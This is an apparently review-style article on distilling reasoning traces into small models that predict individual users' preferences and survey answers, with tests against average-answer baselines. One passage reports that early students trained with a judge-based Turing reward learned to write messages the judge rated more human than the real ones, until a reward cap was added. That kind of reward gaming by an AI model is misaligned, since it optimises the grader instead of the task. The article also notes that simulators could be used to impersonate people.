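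The full method made the 8-billion-parameter student predict positive actions less often. Its score rose from 17.29 to 30.24 for videos, from 20.29 to 32.40 for live streams and from 22.96 to 40.97 for adverts. The shopping score rose much less, from 26.89 to 28.78. Chen and colleagues credit the parts of the trace that infer the user's state and separate rational from random decisions.

Learning how rare likes are probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the answers-only student was trained on the same outcomes and its yes-or-no score rose by less than a point. The traces may help by training the student to generate reasons against a "yes" before it answers. In another published example, the student writes that a woman enjoys celebrity gossip but has no habit of following small accounts, and correctly predicts that she won't follow this one.

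### Which parts of the scheme matter

Chen and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student on traces with one part missing. The full scheme scored 28.80 on yes-or-no questions and 40.98 on messages, compared with 21.78 and 34.39 for free-form traces.

| Part removed | Yes-or-no questions | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| User's distinguishing traits | 25.47 | 31.99 |
| Current state, from the history | 19.65 | 35.47 |
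| Comparison with the content | 24.86 | 35.44 |
| Rational or random | 23.42 | 40.07 |
| Statement of the decision | 23.96 | 36.86 |

Recent behaviour mattered most for predicting actions, and the profile mattered most for predicting wording. That makes sense, because a person's way of writing changes less from hour to hour than their patience with long videos. Oddly, removing the user's state gave a lower yes-or-no score than removing the whole scheme. The other four parts may mislead the student when the user's state is missing, or scores may just vary a lot between training runs.

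Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't cleanly separate the effect of the scheme from that of the filtering. They also warn that the traces are not evidence of what users thought and may carry the teacher's biases. The training and test data come from the same platform and the same months, so the scores don't measure how well the model predicts behaviour on other services or in later periods.

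### How many traces pass by luck

Knowing the answer is one way for a teacher to pass the filter without understanding the person. Guessing is another.

Suppose the teacher has to predict which reply the man with the fig tree will choose. In 20 out of 100 traces, it reasons correctly about him and picks the right reply. In the other 80 it guesses, and about 40 of those guesses are right. The filter therefore keeps about 60 traces, two thirds of which passed by luck.

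More generally, if the teacher understands a share u of the cases and guesses among k options in the rest, then

share that passes = u + (1 − u)/k

share of passing traces that are lucky = (1 − u)/(1 − u + ku)

With u = 0.2, the share of correct answers reached by luck is 67% for two options, 50% for four, and 0.4% for the thousand possible answers to an AIME problem.

When one outcome is much more common than the other, a larger share of the traces that pass are lucky guesses. Suppose users like only one video in ten, and the teacher understands 20% of cases and answers "no" in all the others. It passes 92% of the time, but 78% of its passing traces are lucky guesses.

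Sampling many traces per question can make a correctness filter useless, because a guessing teacher nearly always gets at least one right. If the teacher guesses on 80 of 100 questions and the project keeps one correct trace for every question that has any, it keeps nearly all 100. The dataset is then no better than an unfiltered one.

If the project instead keeps a question only when at least 13 of its 16 traces pick the real choice, a guessing teacher passes about 1% of the time, and the lucky share falls to about 4%. But this filter only removes guesses that vary between attempts. A teacher that stereotypes older people as disliking long texts may pick the short reply all 16 times, and all 16 traces will pass whenever the man happens to choose that reply.

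In OmniSimulator, 3,508 questions had no passing trace, and most of these were hard yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would almost never fail 16 times in a row on such questions, so the teacher must have been confidently wrong about the user on many of them. Chen and colleagues left all 3,508 out of the training data to protect its quality. But in these cases people did something the teacher failed to predict, and they may contain the most information about each individual. Excluding them makes users seem more predictable in the training data than they are.

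### Traces that start from the answer

A simple test shows how much a teacher relies on an answer in its prompt: give it a wrong one. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes this test on multiple-choice questions. The teacher followed the wrong answer 59.1% of the time, writing, for instance, that option A was correct and ruled out the others when the right option was C. A teacher that ignored the hint would still pick that option occasionally by mistake, at a rate of

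(1 − a)/(C − 1)

where a is its accuracy and C is the number of options. The measured rate was about 46 points above this.

With two replies, the formula reduces to 1 − a. If a teacher picks the man's real choice 65% of the time unaided, it favours the other reply 35% of the time. If it favours that other reply 90% of the time when the prompt falsely says he chose it, the hint accounts for 55 percentage points. Any project that shows its teacher the answer can run this test on a few hundred examples before training.

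The student can pick up the same habit. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares students trained on mathematical traces written with and without the answer in view. Students trained on the answer-aware traces more often stated the answer early in their own solutions, even though they weren't given it. The gap in how often they did this was 9.4 points even on the 387 problems that all the students solved. Traces that start from the answer don't show how to search for it, which the student needs to learn.

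*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had access to the correct diagnoses. A leaked label contaminated the student's own output in 33.9% of cases, and accuracy fell by 18 points when that label was wrong. Filtering the training traces reduced contamination to 3 cases in 2,000. The student trained on filtered traces slightly outperformed its teacher, while the one trained on unfiltered traces had no significant advantage.

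A teacher may mention a hint in its reasoning trace even when the hint is not the answer. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), teachers that had seen a grading rubric for medical questions explicitly mentioned it in 70 to 73% of their traces, while teachers that had not seen it mentioned one in almost none. Training the student only on the final responses, with the traces left out of the loss, gave better results.

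Post-hoc rationales can still be useful. OmniSimulator's student scored about 11 points higher on messages than the answers-only version, even though all of its training traces for messages came from a teacher that had seen the answer. Human raters also preferred its messages to those of the untrained model. Explaining a real sentence may draw attention to relevant parts of a user's history even if nobody could have predicted the sentence from them, which could justify using such traces for free text. A choice between two replies is easy to predict without help, so there is little reason to show the teacher the answer.

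### Keeping the answer's wording out

If the teacher has to see the answer, a project can at least stop it from copying the wording. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a user's next message in a chat or a Reddit discussion. Qwen3-8B wrote the reasoning traces and was also the starting point for the student, so there was no larger teacher. Its prompt contained the user's history, a persona, the conversation and the real message, with instructions to write the reasoning that could have led to that message without quoting or closely paraphrasing it. A separate check looked for the message's wording in each trace, and the model rewrote every trace that failed.

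*SelfDR* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar safeguard to product recommendations. A Llama model called the reasoner receives a user's purchases and the next item he bought, and explains why he might want it. A second copy of the model reads the explanation and tries to pick the item from a list. The reasoner is rewarded when the pick is right, so training could teach it to give the answer away. To prevent this, its prompt forbids restating the item's details, and a program masks any run of three or more words in the explanation that matches the title before calculating the reward.

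Neither safeguard hides the meaning. Two-word matches and paraphrases both pass the mask. In one published example, the reasoner's explanation includes the possibility that a shopper may be buying a piece of clothing for a younger family member, a detail missing from the other models' explanations. This could be a fair inference from earlier gifts, or it could give away the item.

In a sample of 2,000 training examples, explanations from the trained reasoner raised the second model's accuracy from 37.3% to 55.2%. Accuracy reached 50.8% with explanations from Claude 3 Haiku and 42.9% with explanations from GPT-5 Chat, a newer and much larger model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a stronger general model does not necessarily write more useful explanations. That seems right, but some of the trained reasoner's advantage may come from better clues.

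The final student neither sees these explanations nor writes its own. It learns to match the second model's probabilities for the items in the list and answers with a single token. On new clothing purchases, its first choice was right 1.18% of the time, up from 0.94% before distillation. Further training on the correct items alone gave 0.92%. These figures are low partly because the right item is often missing from the list of 20. The improvement suggests the explanations contained more than clues to particular items. The student took 109 milliseconds per recommendation, compared with 665 for a rival that writes out its reasoning.

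### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Copying traces was only the first stage for Wang and colleagues. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The judge, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, sees the user's history, the real message and the student's version. It gives a score s from 1 (the real one is clearly human) to 7 (the student's is), and the reward is

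r = (min(s, 5) − 1)/6

A score of 4 means the judge can't tell the student's message from the real one, and it earns a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67, a cap that Wang and colleagues added after early students learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. For each prompt, the student writes four messages, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A separate penalty discourages messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

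In a test with 360 people, participants saw a user's history and guessed which of two messages the user had written. For chats, they picked the model's message 57% of the time after training with the Turing reward, 49% after imitation alone, and 50% after training with a reward for similarity to the real message. For Reddit, the figures were 50%, 41% and 52%. Reinforcement therefore helped, although the Turing reward did no better than the similarity reward on Reddit.

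A result above 50% is strange because it means people found the model's message more typical of the user than the user's own. The student may be exaggerating the user's habits. A convincing message can also be a poor prediction. One version of the simulator scored only 4.7% for similarity in content to the real chat messages. This reward therefore suits projects that need realistic test users for a chatbot, but a project that predicts which reply a user will pick should reward correct predictions. Wang and colleagues also note that such a model could be used to impersonate people.

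*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of this simpler kind. Its students, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, read a sample of someone's writing and decide which of two other texts matches its style. The pairs are built so that the right answer is known. The matching text is either by the same author or a copy of the sample with up to six words replaced by synonyms, and the other text is by a different author or a language model. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the reasoning traces, and a filter removed those that favoured the wrong text.

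The students first imitated these traces. During reinforcement learning, they then received +1 for giving the matching text the higher score, 0 for failing to and −1 for output in the wrong format. The 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy on news articles was 77.6% before training, 86.1% after imitation alone, 83.7% after reinforcement learning alone and 93.8% after both. On kinds of writing absent from the training data, such as blogs and chat logs, the two stages together raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 92.3%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training scored slightly higher on both sets of texts.

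This is good evidence for combining the two stages, but weaker evidence about preferences. The main tests cover only five authors, and some pairs are easy because a text with a few synonyms swapped is almost identical to the sample. The data also lack the noise found in clicks. And the way people write may not match what they like to read. Someone who sends one-line messages may still want detailed calculations about their mortgage.

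### Choosing traces by how much they help

Recommender systems were an early application of this kind of distillation. *Can Small Language Models be Good Reasoners for Sequential Recommendation?* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduced SLIM, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on ChatGPT's step-by-step accounts of shoppers' tastes and fed that model's text into an ordinary recommender. *RDRec* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used a Llama model to extract preferences and product features from customer reviews and trained a much smaller model on them, but the Llama model invented details when reviews were very short.

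A November 2026 system replaces the pass-or-fail filter with a measure of how much each trace helps. Ning, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Reasoning Distillation for LLM Recommendation with Self-Exploration*, collect traces about each shopper from GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and later from the student itself. None of these models sees the next purchase. A recommender then ranks the whole catalogue twice, without a trace and with it, and the trace's score is

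A = (rank without the trace − rank with the trace) / number of items

A trace scores 0.04 if it moves the shopper's purchase from 500th to 100th place in a catalogue of 10,000 items, and it gets a negative score if it moves the purchase down. The student learns to write the highest-scoring trace for each shopper and to give the lowest-scoring one a lower probability.

With traces chosen by rank, the student included the real purchase in its top ten recommendations 4.80% of the time on musical instruments, compared with 3.53% to 3.88% with traces from a single teacher and 4.04% with traces picked at random from the same mixed pool. On CDs, the rates were 5.84% with chosen traces and 5.59% with random ones, a difference within the variation between runs. Choosing traces by rank therefore seems to help, but more in some product categories than in others.

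This approach suits preferences because it keeps the answer out of the teacher's prompt and gives a graded score instead of just right or wrong. Given two replies, a project could compare the probability that a small model assigns to the man's real choice with and without the trace. If the trace raises that probability from 0.55 to 0.70, the gain is log(0.70/0.55), or about 0.24. Nobody has tested this method on preferences, and scoring a trace on a single choice would still reward arguments that are right by luck. Testing the same argument on his earlier choices would expose some of these. "He reads at length only when money is at stake" fits his choices about the kettle, the lasagne and the mortgage, while "older people find long texts tiring" is wrong about the mortgage.

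## Testing whether the model predicts the person or the average

A trace can raise the predicted probability of the man's real choice just by giving reasons for what most people prefer. Tests of the finished student have the same weakness, because a model with no information about individuals can score well by giving everyone the average answer.

### A high score without knowing anyone

Suppose three people rate, from 0 to 100, how much they want three things from a chatbot.

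| | Short answers about the house | Worked figures about money | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the fig tree | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Retired botanist | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Nurse | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Average | 80 | 80 | 20 |

A model that predicts the bottom row for everyone can't distinguish the man from the botanist, but it still scores well. Its predictions are never off by more than 10 points. Its average error is 6.7 points, so its accuracy, taken as 100 minus that error, is 93.3. The correlation between its nine predictions and the nine real answers is 0.96, because all three people want short answers more than jokes.

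To expose this, split each answer z into the item mean m (the bottom row) and the person's deviation d:

z = m + d

The man's deviations are +10, 0 and −10, the botanist's are −10, +10 and 0, and the nurse's are 0, −10 and +10. If ẑ is the model's prediction, then

de-meaned R² = [correlation between (z − m) and (ẑ − m)]²

The correlation is computed over every pair of person and question. A model that always predicts the item mean predicts zero deviation for everyone, so it explains none of the differences between people. If another model predicts the man's three answers exactly and predicts the item mean for the other two people, its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 95.6, but its de-meaned R² is 33%.

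De-meaned R² does not detect an error that is the same on every answer. A model that is always 15 points too low has a de-meaned R² of 100% and an accuracy of 85, so a project should report both numbers.

### The average beats the model in four datasets

*Item-Mean Surrogates* applies this measure to four public datasets. In Twin-2K-500, 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions about themselves, including personality tests and economic choices. The Megastudy recruited from the same pool and had models predict people's answers in 19 new studies. SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments, and ANES is a 2016 survey of American voters. The SocSci210 predictions come from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments, and the table shows its results on the other 40.

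| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The definition of accuracy varies between rows, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. The average answer is more accurate than the model in every row. When the Twin-2K-500 participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, they matched their earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.63. The model reaches 89.0% of that figure, and the average answer reaches 92.6%.

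The average is calculated from other participants' answers to the same question, which gives it an advantage over the untuned models, since they saw none of those answers. It also can't be calculated for a question that nobody has answered yet. But if a model scores below this baseline, its score is not evidence that it predicts anything specific to the individual.

The models made some use of the persona. *Item-Mean Surrogates* randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, and de-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%.

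### Most of what the model misses is stable

In Twin-2K-500, 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations is stable, so noise doesn't excuse low scores. Only 6.4 of those percentage points come from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 54.8 are specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes coriander. The differences in the small table above are all question-specific, since each person's deviations add up to zero.

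GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of the stable question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so much of this part is predictable. The model did much better on ten questions about support for government policies, where it recovered differences accounting for 13.4% of the variance in deviations, than on 29 others, where it recovered 0.4%. The stable part was about as large in both groups of questions. The personas may have contained more information relevant to policy, or the model may have used that information better.

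Longer personas raised de-meaned R² a little in the Megastudy. It was 0.10% when the persona was empty, 2.19% when it listed only demographics, and 4.44% when it included all of the person's earlier survey answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not raise it further.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* also fits a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty that keeps its weights small, to find out how much information the records hold. For each question, the regression learns how some participants' records relate to their deviations, then predicts the deviations of others. It reached a de-meaned R² of 9.00% in the Megastudy, roughly twice the language models' scores, and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, roughly three times their scores.

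The regression had an advantage because it trained on hundreds of answers to the question being tested, while the language model had only the persona. Still, the regression shows that the records contain useful information that the model didn't use. A project whose users have all answered the same questions should try a regression before it distils anything. A regression won't work for a question that only one person has ever asked, such as when to repot his fig tree, because there are no earlier answers to train it on.

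### Fine-tuning made the crowd more realistic and the individuals less so

Two of the datasets include a model both before and after fine-tuning. The Megastudy fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. This raised the typical spread of its predictions for a question from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but its recovery of question-specific differences fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, light fine-tuning on 500 people lowered GPT-4.1-mini's recovery from 5.67 to 0.52 points.

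A model can easily produce a realistic spread of answers while predicting individuals poorly. Shuffling the three ratings within each column of the small table would leave every average and spread unchanged but give most of the answers to the wrong people.

The fine-tuned SocSci210 models improved almost only on experiments they had seen in training. After supervised fine-tuning, de-meaned R² was 7.57% on those experiments and 0.73% on new ones. Preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred outputs over rejected ones, gave 3.65% and 1.83%. GPT-4o-mini, without such training, scored 1.50% and 1.77%.

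A distilled student could also learn how varied people are without learning who differs from whom, and what it learns about individuals might not carry over to new questions. But these models were trained on human answers without teacher traces, so we can't tell from their results what distillation does. Traces link the persona to the answer explicitly, which might teach the student to use the persona better. OmniSimulator's student improved far more with traces than with answers alone. But if the teacher mostly predicts the average, the student can learn little else from it, and filtering for correct answers keeps more traces that give the majority answer. Measuring de-meaned R² before and after training on traces would show which effect is stronger.

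### One persona field becomes the answer

Personas often shift models' answers more than they should. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built personas from 14,000 real respondents in 28 European countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona. On a common scale, the personas accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the respondents' own.

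The models' answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for someone with the same profile, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual person's answer. Repeated runs of the same persona did not reproduce individual differences either, varying only 12% as much as real people with the same profile.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, show how this can happen. They had 37 models answer a 68-question survey as real Lithuanian employees, based on 11 profile fields such as age, job role and how personally relevant the employee found recent changes at work. For the statement "I don't like changes", they compared 30 employees' answers with those of 31 models, each of which answered 20 times per employee.

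On average, a model's answers correlated at 0.05 with those of the employee it was imitating. They correlated at −0.72 with the field on personal relevance, while that correlation among all 263 employees was only −0.14. In effect, the models predicted that anyone who found the changes irrelevant would dislike change.

One woman rated the relevance of the changes 9 out of 10 but reported the strongest dislike in the group, 4 on the five-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 2 for her in 19 of 20 attempts. Another woman rated the relevance 2 out of 10 and her dislike 3, but the model always predicted 4 or 5 for her. GPT-5.4-mini's average answer was 1.99, close to the group's 2.07, because it answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts.

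This example covers one question and 30 people, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is. Models also don't exaggerate the effect of every profile field. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the job role in a profile, answers shifted by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the 0.46 that separates real managers from other staff. For education, the shift was 0.33, less than the human difference of 0.44.

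The audit also compares the language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often people give each answer and how their answers to different questions correlate. Fitted only to answers from employees other than the 100 being simulated, the copula scored 0.82 on the audit's index of similarity to the human data. The best language model scored 0.81, and the 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89.

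In October, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) added 11 newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and none scored above the copula. The paper also tested fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. All fourteen were worse at predicting a person's own answers than the frequency of each answer among other employees.

A regression on the same profile fields improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. The profiles therefore seem to hold too little information about individual answers in this survey for a better model to predict them much more accurately. In Twin-2K-500, by contrast, the regression used plenty of information that the model had missed. A project can run such a regression first to decide whether to look for a better persona or a better model.

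### Matching words instead of understanding the person

A model given someone's earlier answers might predict their other answers well just by matching similar wording. Someone who agrees that a self-driving car would be fun will probably also agree that it would be enjoyable, and predicting this takes no insight into the person.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, compared three language models with a baseline that relies only on similarity in meaning. The baseline turns each possible answer to a hidden question into a sentence, then picks the sentence closest in meaning to something the person has already said. It measures closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The study used two surveys, one on automated cars (22 questions, 500 people) and one on light electric vehicles (21 questions, 426 people). The models and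 the baseline saw 20, 50 or 80% of each person's answers and predicted the rest.

All three language models beat the similarity method on automated cars. On electric vehicles, none did when given only 20% of the answers, about four per person. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat it with 50% and 80% of the answers, GPT-5.6 Luna only with 50%, and Mistral 4 Small with neither. The survey on automated cars is public, so it may have been in the models' training data, which could explain part of their lead there.

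Many persona projects have only 5 to 15 choices per user, close to the range where the language models lost their advantage. The similarity method takes little compute and is a useful second baseline. In the fig tree example, it would find the man's past question most similar to the new one and choose the reply most like the one he picked then.

### Restoring individual differences

One response to these findings is to give simulated people stable quirks. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that opinions on unrelated political issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in simulated Americans as in real ones. The simulated people followed their party's line too closely. Raising the sampling temperature weakens these correlations, but only by making each simulated person answer more randomly.

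Their method adds three things to the usual demographic profile: a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and statements that the person is more liberal or conservative than others in their party on certain issues. People with little interest in politics get more of these deviations. The method then sharpens each set of answer probabilities p:

new p ∝ p^(1/τ), with τ = 0.15

This turns a 60–40 split between two answers into about 94–6, so the simulated person answers much the same way each time. A final step adjusts the totals to match published poll results for each party.

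When real people took a survey twice, ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. With a Qwen model, 7.4% of answers crossed it for the new personas and 14.9 to 18.1% for the alternatives. At 90% of human consistency, the error in the correlations between questions was 1.65 for the new personas and 2.15 for the best alternative, compared with a difference of 1.10 between two samples of real people.

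The quirks, however, are drawn at random and are unrelated to any particular person's answers. Bang and colleagues state that their method matches the population, not individual respondents. It could supply a varied set of test users for a chatbot, but it can't help predict what the man with the fig tree will choose.

Adapting the model itself to each user is more relevant to that task. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, first train one LoRA update on everyone's answers and split it into three matrices, U, Σ and V. They then freeze these and train a small correction C for each user:

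W_user = W + s · U(Σ + C)Vᵀ

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, and s sets the strength of the update. U and V hold patterns that all users share, and C changes how strongly each pattern counts for one person. In Li and colleagues' example, C has 4,096 parameters per weight matrix, whereas a separate LoRA update for each user would need 524,288. Two more vectors, for habits outside the shared patterns, bring the total to 12,288. Training on 20 to 40 of a user's answers takes one or two minutes on a single A100 graphics card.

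Li and colleagues report that their method generalises better than earlier methods that train an update for each user. Removing the user's correction leaves a model that has learned only from the whole group, which can serve as a control. The correction is worth storing if the model does better with it than without it on questions the user has never answered.

### When the average is enough

Some projects don't need to predict individuals. A company choosing a default length for its chatbot's replies only needs to know what most users prefer. In the Megastudy, the models' average answer to each question correlated at 0.77 with the human average, which may be good enough for a first look. Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for exploring the direction of an effect, testing a draft questionnaire and comparing broad groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also accept them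 for pilot studies of an effect's direction, but recommend a statistical model for calculating how many people a study needs.

Even group results need checking against real data. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished Korean survey from 2010 in which shoppers chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. Their baseline was the overall human distribution of answers, ignoring the promotions. Several models predicted the choice of brand better than this baseline, but none predicted the number of packs better. The best model's distance from the human distribution was 1.467, compared with 0.641 for the baseline. Prompting the models to reason before answering moved their distributions further from the human ones, so simulators trained on reasoning traces may have the same problem.

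### A test protocol for preference prediction

A project that does claim to predict individuals should run five tests.

1. **New users.** Keep all the data of some users out of training. At test time, build each persona only from choices the user made before the ones to be predicted.
2. **New questions.** Hold out whole topics as well as individual questions, so that the student can't succeed by remembering how people answered something similar.
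3. **The average-answer baseline.** Have several users judge the same pairs of replies, and predict each user's choice from the majority of the others. In most chatbot logs only one user sees each pair, so the closest substitute is a reward model trained on many users without any personal information.
4. **Shuffled personas.** Run the student again with another user's persona, preferably someone of similar age and background. The drop in accuracy measures how much the student relies on the right person's details.
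5. **Human retest.** Ask some users to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later.

De-meaned R² also works for choices. If picking reply A counts as 1 and picking reply B as 0, the item mean is the share of users who picked A, and the prediction is the student's probability for A.

The retest also gives a rough ceiling for accuracy. Suppose a user picks the reply they really prefer with probability q each time, independently. Their two choices agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², and a perfect predictor, which always names the preferred reply, is right with probability

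q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If users repeat 82% of their choices, the ceiling is 90%, not 82%. The true ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder to choose between than others, or if users remember what they picked the first time.

The test set has to be large because the gains are small. At 70% accuracy, 1,000 independent pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.8 points, which is wider than the gain from any single kind of user information in the PRISM tests with o3. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 8,000 pairs, or more if many come from the same users. Comparing two versions of the student on the same pairs reduces the number needed.

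Few researchers run such tests. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reviews 52 empirical papers that use simulated people. Of these, 35 check only the averages, 11 also check the distributions, and 6 compare predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those six reports the average-answer baseline.

Among distilled predictors, OmniSimulator meets the new-user test, but only within one platform and period. PersRM-R1 comes close to the new-question test by including unfamiliar kinds of writing. P-GenRM includes a reward model without personal information, which can substitute for the average-answer baseline. Its lower score with only similar users' data is a partial version of the shuffled-persona test. A human retest is harder to add afterwards, because click logs rarely record the same user facing the same choice twice.

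## Errors and habits the student copies from traces

All five tests evaluate only the student's predictions. A student can pass them and still write bad reasons, because fine-tuning trains it on every token of the teacher's traces, even when the reasoning in them is unsound.

A trace can end in a wrong answer. It can also contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer. And it carries the teacher's habits of style, such as starting a new thought with "Wait", which may be harmless. A filter that checks answers removes only the wrong answers. It would keep this trace for the carpet problem:

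> The area is 11 × 15 = 155 square feet. She already has 16, so she needs 155 − 16 = 149 more.

Both calculations are wrong, but the errors cancel out, so 149 is correct. The same fault appears in the argument that the man with the fig tree will pick reply A because older people find long texts tiring.

### Corrupted content and broken structure

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how much wrong steps matter. They altered 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in various ways and fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version. The student averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests before training and 66.3% after training on the intact traces. It still reached 63.1% after training on traces that all ended in a wrong answer.

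The table gives the scores after other changes. For the last row, Li and colleagues replaced steps with steps from other correct traces.

| Change | 20% of digits or words, 33% of steps | 50% of digits or words, 67% of steps | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits made random | 64.5% | 64.2% | 2.7% |
| Marker words such as "wait" removed | 62.3% | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
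| Steps deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

The small differences in score are unreliable. Removing half of the marker words did less damage than removing a fifth, and one of the four tests, AIME, has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by 0.8 points. The 3.2-point loss from training on traces with wrong answers may be partly chance. The losses from heavily disrupting the order of steps are too large to be chance.

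The student also reached 62.0% with 70% of the digits randomised, then collapsed when all of them were random. A short calculation suggests why. If a share c of the digits is random and the student learns the resulting frequencies exactly, then

probability of the right digit = (1 − c) + c/10

probability of each wrong digit = c/10

With c = 0.7, these are 0.37 and 0.07, so the right digit is still by far the most likely. With c = 1, each of the ten digits has a probability of 0.1, and the student has nothing to learn from them.

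This protects the student only against random errors. If a teacher makes the same mistake every time, the wrong token becomes the most likely one and the student learns it. The stereotype about older people is this kind of error.

Shuffling all the steps left the student no better than before training, and deleting or replacing them all made it worse. Its responses still sounded like a reasoning model's. After training on shuffled traces, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on replaced steps, it sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Deleting steps also shortened the student's responses, which may explain part of the drop in performance from deletion, but replacing steps kept the traces about as long as before. A clean-up script that cuts or reorders steps can therefore do more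 harm than occasional arithmetic errors.

### Right answers after wrong traces

In a long mathematical trace, later steps use earlier results. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested much shorter traces, for questions about a given text. Each trace names the type of question and then quotes the facts needed to answer it, so a program can check both parts. They trained some students on correct traces, some on traces with the wrong type and the wrong facts, and some without traces. The final answers in the training data were always correct.

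One question was where else a man worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A Llama student trained on incorrect traces cited a job at an air force college in 1959, but still correctly answered with the museum.

The table shows how often the students answered correctly. CoTemp has questions about overlapping dates, MARCO has real search queries, and bAbI has simple reading puzzles.

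| Student and dataset | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, CoTemp | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, CoTemp | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

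Training on correct traces gave better results than training on incorrect ones in three of the six rows and worse results in the other three. On CoTemp, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 82.0% with correct traces and 79.3% with incorrect ones, but it scored highest, at 82.9%, when trained without traces.

Bhambri and colleagues report that a correct trace led to a correct answer on only 28% of the test problems, partly because the students seldom wrote a correct trace. The mismatch between traces and answers is clearer on bAbI. After training on correct traces, the Llama student answered 22.6% of the questions correctly with a correct trace and 71.5% correctly with a wrong trace, so about three quarters of its right answers followed a wrong trace.

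The trace also barely predicted whether the answer would be right. The student quoted the right facts 24.7% of the time and answered correctly 94.4% of the time. If the two were unrelated, both would happen on about 23% of questions (0.247 × 0.944), which is close to the observed rate. Bhambri and colleagues also ran a statistical test on CoTemp-style students trained on incorrect traces and found no significant link. That is weaker evidence, because those students learned from examples where the trace never supported the answer.

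These results probably differ from the mathematics results because of what the traces contain. The CoTemp traces averaged about 45 tokens and held no intermediate result, so a student could find the answer in the text without using its own trace. Preference traces are probably more like the CoTemp traces than like a long calculation, since a student can pick reply A or B without relying on the reason it writes down.

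### Reading a trace as an explanation

Bhambri and colleagues then asked 100 people to rate traces on a five-point scale. Each group of 25 saw one type: full DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations of them that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, or the short rule-based traces from the first experiment. The full traces scored 3.31 for helping participants understand why the model reached its conclusion, compared with 4.29 for the explanations, 4.53 for the summaries and 4.86 for the rule-based traces. Participants also found the full traces the most demanding to read, rating them 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the rule-based traces.

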